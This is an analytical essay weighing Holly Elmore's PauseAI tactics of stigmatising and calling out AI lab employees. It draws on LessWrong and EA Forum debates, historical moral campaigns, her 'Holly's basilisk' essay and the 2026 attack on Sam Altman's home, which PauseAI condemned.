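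This argument is also in some tension with her later one. In 2023 she presented the outside game as a complement to an inside game that was already strong. If she now persuades safety-minded people to leave the labs, fewer will remain there to use the pressure she creates. The moderates who benefit could instead be legislators or policy groups, and her move to Washington suggests that she has them in mind.

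The window has moved since 2023, but a book's argument and a government's action are more obvious causes than stigma. Elmore told Shapira that new members still come to PauseAI every day because of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and that the book had clearly affected Senator Bernie Sanders. She also said that people became much more willing to believe AI could be stopped after the White House acted in 2026 to restrict Fable, an Anthropic model.

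### Making the warnings believable

The argument about credibility is the most distinctively Elmore's. It extends her idea of the missing mood from protests to friendships. In this view, people who warn about AI but congratulate a friend on joining a lab don't seem to believe their own warnings, and withholding the congratulations would remove the contradiction. She wrote in 2023 that it was "not intuitive to most people" that anyone would help build a dangerous technology to protect others from it.

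For this to work, people in AI safety would have to change how they feel as well as how they talk. Elmore wrote in June 2025 that "it should hurt to work with AI companies" and that people should look for excuses not to, even when they had an important reason to maintain the relationship. She thought the reaction to the Fable restrictions showed how far people in the field had drifted. She told Shapira that many technical safety people said they wanted regulation, but when the government finally stopped a model, they complained that it had got the details wrong.

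Replies to her farewell illustrate the gap she describes. One commenter cited a survey in which only 5 percent of EA Forum users wanted to accelerate AI, while 39 percent wanted either to pause now or never to build artificial general intelligence. Another answered that the farewell was mainly about a different group, people who stay friendly with the labs despite believing the labs may well kill everyone. Both commenters can be right, because a community may hold fairly radical opinions that outsiders would never guess from its social life.

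No study tests whether colder relations with lab staff would make the public more worried about AI. Simpson and colleagues suspect that a group's tactics mattered more than its aims in their experiments because people judge a group more by what it does than by what it says, which fits Elmore's reasoning. But in 2023, when the AI safety community was on good terms with the labs, most Americans already told pollsters they were worried about AI, so any mixed signals from those good relations had not prevented widespread worry.

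People at the labs are also some of the movement's best witnesses. Company chief executives and leading AI scientists signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and one of Miller's critics argued that the public relies on such experts to decide whether the risk is real or science fiction. Shaming them might make them less willing to speak, but not necessarily less believable, since people tend to trust an admission that goes against the speaker's interests, even from someone they dislike.

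Elmore's approach can also stigmatize and drive away people who agree with her, without making the movement's message any clearer. Someone who had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her 2023 post, replied to *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that writing off "people like me" was a mistake. The donor agreed that EAs working on AI development should stop, but objected to her treating everyone else in EA as complicit.

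### What earlier campaigns condemned

Elmore's 2023 examples of successful advocacy include abolition, women's suffrage, the temperance movement, the campaign against drunk driving and farm animal welfare. Miller adds chemical weapons and human cloning. These cases show that moral campaigns can change the law, though Elmore concedes that cause and effect are hard to prove. Few of these campaigns worked by making a job shameful. The suffragists she cites lobbied and embarrassed politicians, and animal welfare groups pressured companies and won ballot measures.

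Mothers Against Drunk Driving condemned drunk driving itself and had no need to shame brewers or bartenders. Drunk driving was already illegal when the group began in 1980, so stigma reinforced an existing law. It then helped to pass others, including those setting the drinking age at 21. Elmore has no such law to build on, since training a frontier model is legal.

The temperance movement is closer to her method. With the slogan "the lips that touch liquor shall never touch mine", supporters threatened to withhold affection from drinkers, much as she withholds friendship from lab staff. Stigma came decades before national Prohibition in 1920, which is the order her argument requires. But it fell largely on customers, and the ban lasted only 13 years, evidently because the campaign had not persuaded enough people to keep it.

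Miller says that revulsion at mustard gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to ban chemical weapons, but a full ban took decades. An international declaration had prohibited gas shells in 1899, and armies used gas anyway. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, but a general treaty against developing and stockpiling them came only in 1993. The ban PauseAI wants is also on development. Disapproval of chemical weapons fell mainly on the weapons rather than on the people who developed them. Fritz Haber, the chemist who led Germany's gas programme, received a Nobel Prize for his work on ammonia a year after the war ended.

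Human cloning is the better precedent for that kind of ban. In Miller's account, cloning became taboo in the 1990s, and laws and scientific norms against it soon followed. Researchers had good reason to fear for their reputations. But no company was earning billions from human cloning, and campaigners didn't have to persuade a large workforce to give up its salaries.

Most stigma around AI today also isn't aimed at lab jobs. *AI slop and shame* (2026), a blog essay, observes that critics who can't match the tech companies' money typically try to stigmatize using AI and what it produces. Someone who would be embarrassed to post an AI-generated picture might still be impressed to meet an engineer from OpenAI. Elmore focuses on lab work instead. She told Shapira that she sometimes uses language models, though she limits her use and never lets them write for her.

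### Public opinion and hiring

The polls Elmore relied on in 2023 showed broad support for caution. In the week after the Future of Life Institute's letter, YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and got 51 percent. That August, 58 percent supported a six-month pause. Majorities were larger on broader questions. In another August poll, 76 percent worried about extinction from machine intelligence, and 82 percent said tech executives couldn't be trusted to regulate themselves.

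Her 2026 figure of 60 to 80 percent, for which she named no poll, is in much the same range. The questions probably differ, so a real increase is possible, but the figures are no evidence that protests and call-outs have changed many minds.

They also don't show that the public would join in shaming anyone. None of those 2023 questions was about whether it is wrong to work at an AI company, and a person can want strict rules for an industry without thinking badly of its employees. Public agreement matters to an objection that one critic raised with Miller on LessWrong. The critic argued that disapproval seems to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are vegetarian. But where few people object to eating meat, calling meat-eaters evil makes onlookers decide which side is the villain, and they may choose the accuser.

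Miller replied that most people were already worried about AI but didn't know how many others agreed, and that stigma could work once they found out. Elmore similarly told Shapira that some people find it too weird to oppose a new technology, and that PauseAI US gives them company. This is a reasonable answer about public support for caution. But Miller needs a majority that disapproves of the researchers, and the polls don't show one.

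There is little sign that stigma is hurting recruitment at frontier labs. Elmore herself says that many people in EA who used to deny any connection with Anthropic now work there. She also thinks lab jobs are still the most exciting ones available to people in her old circles, which is partly why she attacks the prestige of those jobs.

Elmore suggested to Shapira another way that disapproval might affect a lab. She suspects that Anthropic makes some of its public statements, including those about a possible pause, to reassure employees who have begun to doubt the company. Shapira wondered whether potential recruits could act almost like a union and refuse to join until the company met their conditions. If either is right, a lab might change course to keep people who care what outsiders think of them. But Elmore still advises those people to quit, and a lab would have less reason to reassure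 its staff once they had gone.

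## Whom to condemn, and how

When Elmore wrote in June 2025 that "it should hurt to work with AI companies", she was mainly criticizing people who collaborate with the labs from outside. Five minutes earlier, she had complained of a "serious courage problem" in EA, meaning that people feared losing legitimacy if they opposed the companies. She wanted people to be reluctant to work with the labs, but she did not require them to refuse. Kran, the technical researcher who shared her disappointment, replied that he works with the labs when it improves safety. Her norm would allow this as long as he kept looking for reasons to stop.

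Elmore is stricter with lab employees. That April, she had told everyone working at a frontier lab to "wake up and quit", whatever their job.

Critics of the labs disagree about whether to condemn the work, a person's choice to do it, or the person. Capabilities staff are the obvious targets, but critics disagree about safety staff, who work for the same companies, and about some commentators and funders, who build nothing themselves but are friendly with people who do. PauseAI Global rules out attacks on character but allows criticism of what anyone at a lab does. Elmore, by contrast, told Shapira that she had called one Anthropic employee a bad person. Her targets also include people who have never worked for a lab.

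### Evil work and evil people

The fullest argument about this took place on LessWrong in the summer of 2025, in the comments on Soares's essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, published the essay. In it, Soares urged people to state their fears about AI "loudly and often". He argued that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and take the belief less seriously.

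Miller replied to Soares, who was writing about risk, that people also needed the courage to judge those responsible for it. He wanted the AI safety community to denounce the industry's leaders, staff, funders, lobbyists and online defenders as "traitors to our species", and he included the labs' safety staff, whose work he considers public relations. He argued from moral psychology that people direct moral anger at other people much more readily than at abstractions such as runaway competition. Like Elmore, he thought that staying polite made the movement's warnings look insincere, because a parent who thinks somebody is endangering their child denounces that person.

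Miller would eventually offer redemption to lab staff who blew the whistle on their employers and joined the campaign, but only after intense shame, ostracism and a few months of despair. Elmore's terms are easier. Even in her angry farewell, *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told lab employees that they could always contact her if they needed help leaving. A wavering employee can accept her offer today but has a reason to put off accepting Miller's.

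One commenter answered Miller with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prays for the death of some hooligans who torment him, and his wife Berurya corrects him. She says the psalm he relies on asks for sins to cease, so he should pray for the hooligans to stop sinning. The commenter was happy to tell a lab employee "The work you're doing is evil", but not "You're evil", because calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually, though the same commenter did call a few famous people in AI evil.

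Miller accepted that he was polarizing people and said that was his aim. He argued that safety researchers had kept talking with AI developers for a decade, and development had only sped up. He also thought high pay made individual employees responsible for the wrongdoing, because companies were paying them enough to ignore their own qualms.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, favoured attaching moral stigma to lab jobs and had protested outside the companies, once bringing his mother. But he reserved the word "evil" for people who would do enormous damage in almost any setting, and he doubted that most lab staff were like that, since someone can do something terrible in one job and behave well everywhere else. He asked Miller for a practical guide to holding a firm moral line with friends at the labs without destroying all of one's friendships.

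That request points to a weakness in both Miller's and Elmore's positions. A person who accepts that lab work is wrong still has to decide whether to go to a former housemate's wedding, and "denounce them" doesn't help much with that. Elmore at least has a rule for herself, but she has already left the community where most of these friendships are.

Several commenters in the thread had been using Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations to the Nazi death camps, to work out what makes a person evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI, wrote that he was one of the people this stigma was supposed to deter, and that it didn't motivate him to interact with anyone who held such views. Much of his extended family had died in the Holocaust, and he found the comparison abhorrent. He added that he took the risk from AI very seriously and was open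 to talking with people who disagreed with him.

Barak is only one employee, and he drew his line at Nazi comparisons. His reply shows that a badly chosen comparison can drive someone away, but not that he would walk away from someone who simply told him to quit. A commenter suggested two better comparisons: Thomas Midgley, who insisted that his leaded petrol was safe despite the evidence, and Edward Teller, who kept wanting bigger hydrogen bombs.

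Another participant thought critics should target chief executives rather than ordinary researchers, because the executives have less moral standing to lose. He noted that the suffragette Constance Lytton described the policemen and prison guards she met as good people and blamed their leaders. In a separate exchange with Miller, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he wanted stigma for everyone responsible for building superhuman AI, but not for people merely associated with it, such as developers of self-driving cars or people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed and exempted narrow AI. They didn't settle whether the stigma should extend to labs' safety staff, the case that matters most to Elmore's audience.

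### The Carlsmith case

In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic after years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In a long post, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of destroying humanity's entire future. He set out the objections to taking the job and concluded that he might still do enough good there to justify it. Elmore responded "Sellout" on Twitter and called the post "grade A cope".

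It is hard to say whether calling someone a "sellout" condemns the person or the choice. The word labels a person, but for a single decision, and they could stop deserving it by resigning. Elmore told Shapira that she hadn't thought the word particularly harsh.

Elmore was reacting to the congratulations as much as to Carlsmith's move to Anthropic. He was widely liked in EA, and she thought his arrival reassured other Anthropic employees that they had chosen well. She called him a sellout to take away some of that reassurance. She also objected to the idea that writing out the reasons against an action makes the action acceptable. This is a fair complaint about the people who praised his post, if they were praising its thoroughness. But Carlsmith's candour also gave his critics their material. If the most open recruits get the harshest treatment, the next one may join without saying anything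 publicly.

The criticism spread well beyond Elmore's followers. She said it struck a nerve and led to magazine articles, and it began what she calls her "call-out phase". One journalist who interviewed her that winter had at first felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, but wrote that her reply made him wonder whether he had been too forgiving. Carlsmith took the job anyway and was still at Anthropic in mid-2026.

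### The benefit of the doubt

Elmore defended her call-outs in two essays in late June 2026 and then in the interview with Shapira. She wrote in *On callouts* that hesitating to correct people who are building dangerous AI would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She told Shapira that the AI industry depends on the benefit of the doubt, because people who extend it never have to act. She calls this "toxic charity". She argues that if critics may say only what a person would admit about themselves, anyone can hide a bad motive by not admitting it. In her experience, polite argument also fails, because lab staff have a practised answer to it.

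Shapira agreed with much of this but wanted Elmore to separate her moral judgments from her claims about people's motives. He found it valuable that she tells people joining a lab is wrong, because hardly anyone else says it. But he thought she was guessing when she told them why they really joined. A critic who makes ten such guesses will get some right and some wrong, and the people she is wrong about will have a good reason to ignore her moral argument too. He said she should at least label a guess as a guess. Elmore answered that motives can't be off limits because they drive what people do, and that listeners can judge for themselves.

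Shapira is more convincing in this exchange. Elmore's point about the benefit of the doubt is strong when it concerns danger, because a company that might cause a catastrophe should have to show that its product is safe. It doesn't apply to private motives, because the danger doesn't depend on them. If joining Anthropic is wrong, it is wrong for a sincere recruit too. Elmore concedes that only the target can know whether she has guessed their motives correctly, so neither she nor her audience can ever find out that she was mistaken.

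Her criticism is much easier to assess when it is about something a person has said. In April 2026 she called Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, a "traitor". He had said on a podcast that if he had to choose between the West Coast AI community usurping power from the US government and the government "sort of taking over the world", he would side with the West Coast. Elmore took this as support for a coup. Shapira suggested that Ball might have meant only that private companies do some things better than the state. "Traitor" is a harsh word for someone answering a hypothetical question, but anyone can listen to the clip and judge whether it is fair.

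Elmore can fail the same test. She criticizes Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers each new AI model in detail, for warning of disaster while enthusing about Claude, Anthropic's model. She compares him to a bank regulator whose office and friends are all in the bank. When Shapira asked whether she thought the newsletter was consistently positive about Anthropic and never criticized it, she said yes. She was wrong, since Mowshowitz wrote scathingly about version 3.0 of Anthropic's scaling policy, in which the company retreated from earlier commitments. Her narrower complaint, that his enthusiasm makes his warnings harder to take seriously, may still be right.

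Shapira then asked why she had spared him, given that he gushes about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and owns shares in Google. Elmore said investing in AI companies was "playing with fire", but noted that Shapira mostly interviews people and doesn't promote new models. She also admitted that their friendship might be protecting him. Her answer was honest but awkward, because she had left EA over its members going easy on their friends.

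Yudkowsky's objection is available only through Elmore, who told Shapira that a long conversation with Yudkowsky had more or less ended their relationship. By her account, he disliked her calling out lab employees and repeatedly compared it to executing prisoners of war. He also objected to what he saw as a "woke" habit of punishing people who won't help enforce your rules, and said he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. Elmore found the comparison to executions absurd. "They're not my prisoners," she recalled telling him. "They actually are building AI." In her view, she was only speaking, from a distance, about what people were doing.

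That is a good answer about lab staff, but it doesn't cover Mowshowitz, who isn't building AI, or the staff of Coefficient Giving. Elmore has also urged someone at Coefficient Giving to quit, arguing that the funder's technical safety programmes mostly prepare people for lab jobs, though she gave no figures. Yudkowsky's reported worry about enforcement applies more strongly the further her targets are from building AI.

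### Does anger win people over?

Elmore told Shapira that she says many things with more anger than necessary, and that she has stopped taking replies on Twitter because she gets too heated. But she thinks that hurting people's feelings sometimes makes them examine themselves, and that demands for politeness are often a way to avoid the subject.

Chris Leong replied to Elmore's June 2025 posts, agreeing that many people in AI governance lacked courage but doubting that comments like hers would give them any. He wrote that shouting works better when somebody has already sketched a clear and realistic path. Elmore was asking readers to feel differently about the labs, which is harder to act on than an invitation to a protest.

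The dispute was sharpest in the comments on a later EA Forum post, in which Elmore explained why she no longer considered herself part of EA and told readers they had "lost the plot". A commenter named Tristan asked her to consider whether her donors had come from her angry posts or from the earlier ones that argued for a pause. Elmore accused him of threatening to stop caring about the issue because she had made him uncomfortable. Another commenter then pointed out that Tristan had worked with a member of her team on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress, and suggested that she was sometimes "shooting at the wrong targets".

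One person in the thread defended Elmore, and thought an antagonistic tone helped attract people on the edges of EA who were tired of its manners and its deference to large organizations. Such people exist, and a poll of the forum's regulars would miss many of them. Elmore herself said she wanted people to join because they believed in the work, and that how nice she was shouldn't matter.

The forum's votes provide a little evidence. One commenter found that Elmore's posts on AI had generally done well over about two years, but the sharpest ones did worse. Her April 2025 post telling lab staff to quit had a net score of only 3 from 60 votes, so a good many readers must have approved of it. Her complaint about EA's courage problem was just as harsh and scored 39, so tone evidently isn't the only thing that matters to these readers. Votes don't measure whether a post changed anyone's mind,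 or whether a reader who voted against it later turned down a job.

Tristan's case is more informative than the scores. Whatever effect anger has on opponents, Elmore directed hers at an ally who already agreed with her strategy and was arguing about how to win more support for it.

### Holly's basilisk

Elmore's harshest warning to lab staff, *Holly's basilisk*, is named after Roko's basilisk, an old LessWrong thought experiment. In the original, a future superintelligence tortures people who knew it might exist and didn't help build it, which supposedly gives people a reason to help. Elmore reverses the threat, so that those who did help have something to fear.

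Her scenario begins with a "warning shot", an AI disaster terrible enough to turn the public against the technology but small enough to survive. Governments impose a pause, and people look for someone to hold responsible. The companies have already supplied much of the evidence by describing the danger in public while continuing to build. Arguing that they broke no law wouldn't protect them, because that defence failed at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes against humanity. She imagines "the Berkeley trials" and tells lab staff that they would probably go to jail.

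She was more cautious in conversation with Shapira. She said she wasn't proposing a particular law and cared about punishment only as far as it helped prevent the problem. She ruled out vigilante justice and said she wasn't advocating executions. She thought prison would be just for people who knowingly put everyone at risk, but that it might be wiser to spare those who cooperated. She mainly wanted employees to imagine the trial and quit while they could.

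Shapira would not go as far as Elmore on retroactive punishment. He thought campaigners should first get a pause written into law, and that anyone who then broke it should be punished. In the United States they would have little choice, since the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. An international tribunal might have more freedom, but Nuremberg is a weaker precedent than Elmore suggests. Crimes against humanity were a new charge there, but murder was already a crime everywhere, and treaties already covered many of the war crimes. Training a language model doesn't resemble murder or a war crime. Elmore also describes Eichmann as a man who found it easy to follow orders, but that view is out of date. Historians such as Bettina Stangneth have argued that he was a committed antisemite who pretended at his trial to be a dull bureaucrat.

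A court would also need to establish what a company had done. Elmore's essay accuses Anthropic of involvement in a bombing in Iran in February 2026 that killed 120 children, but she told Shapira that nobody may ever know exactly what happened.

The basilisk also has an incentive problem, because lab leaders have one more reason to fight a pause if it leads to trials. A commenter on the essay had a better version of the threat. If the companies stopped soon, he would accept seeing their leaders praised as heroes and would leave most of their other harms to ordinary law. He would demand a tribunal only if they carried on and caused a catastrophe. This gives the leaders a reason to stop early, while Elmore's version mostly rewards individuals who resign.

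### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. PauseAI condemned the attack. Elmore told Shapira that the suspect had posted only a few times on PauseAI Global's Discord server and had written nothing violent. She said moderators had warned him about a remark along the lines of "this is the end". The group says he never completed the steps to join. PauseAI US runs a separate server.

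These facts show that the suspect sought out people who wanted to pause AI, but not that anything he read from them led him to violence. Nothing links him to Elmore's call-outs.

There is still a serious argument that rhetoric is partly responsible in cases like this. Someone who believes that a few identifiable people are about to kill every child on Earth, and that governments won't stop them, may conclude that violence is self-defence. Language that casts those people as enemies makes that conclusion easier to reach. Months before the attack, one commenter in the 2025 LessWrong thread was reluctant to call named individuals evil, fearing that it would dehumanize them and erode basic standards of decency towards them. Miller's "traitors to our species", which comes right after an appeal to parents' instinct to defend their children, carries more of this risk than "sellout" does.

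The argument doesn't work against the warning itself. If AI might kill everyone, people have to be able to say so. The heads of the labs have also said that it might. The risk that one listener might commit a crime doesn't justify withholding a true and important warning from the public. Campaigners can keep offering lawful ways to act and remove people who reject them, as Elmore did with the activists who went on to found Stop AI.

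Elmore argued in her own defence that if PauseAI can inspire an attack on Altman by saying that AI is dangerous, as her accuser claimed, then her accuser can inspire an attack on her by calling her a violent revolutionary. She had received some frightening comments, and she wrote of her accuser that if anyone hurt her because of the accusation, "my blood is on her hands". Her defence relies on the accusation being false, whereas she believes her own warnings are true. But she has accepted that a speaker can share the blame for what a stranger does with a false claim about a named person. The same standard would apply to her guesses about why people join the labs.
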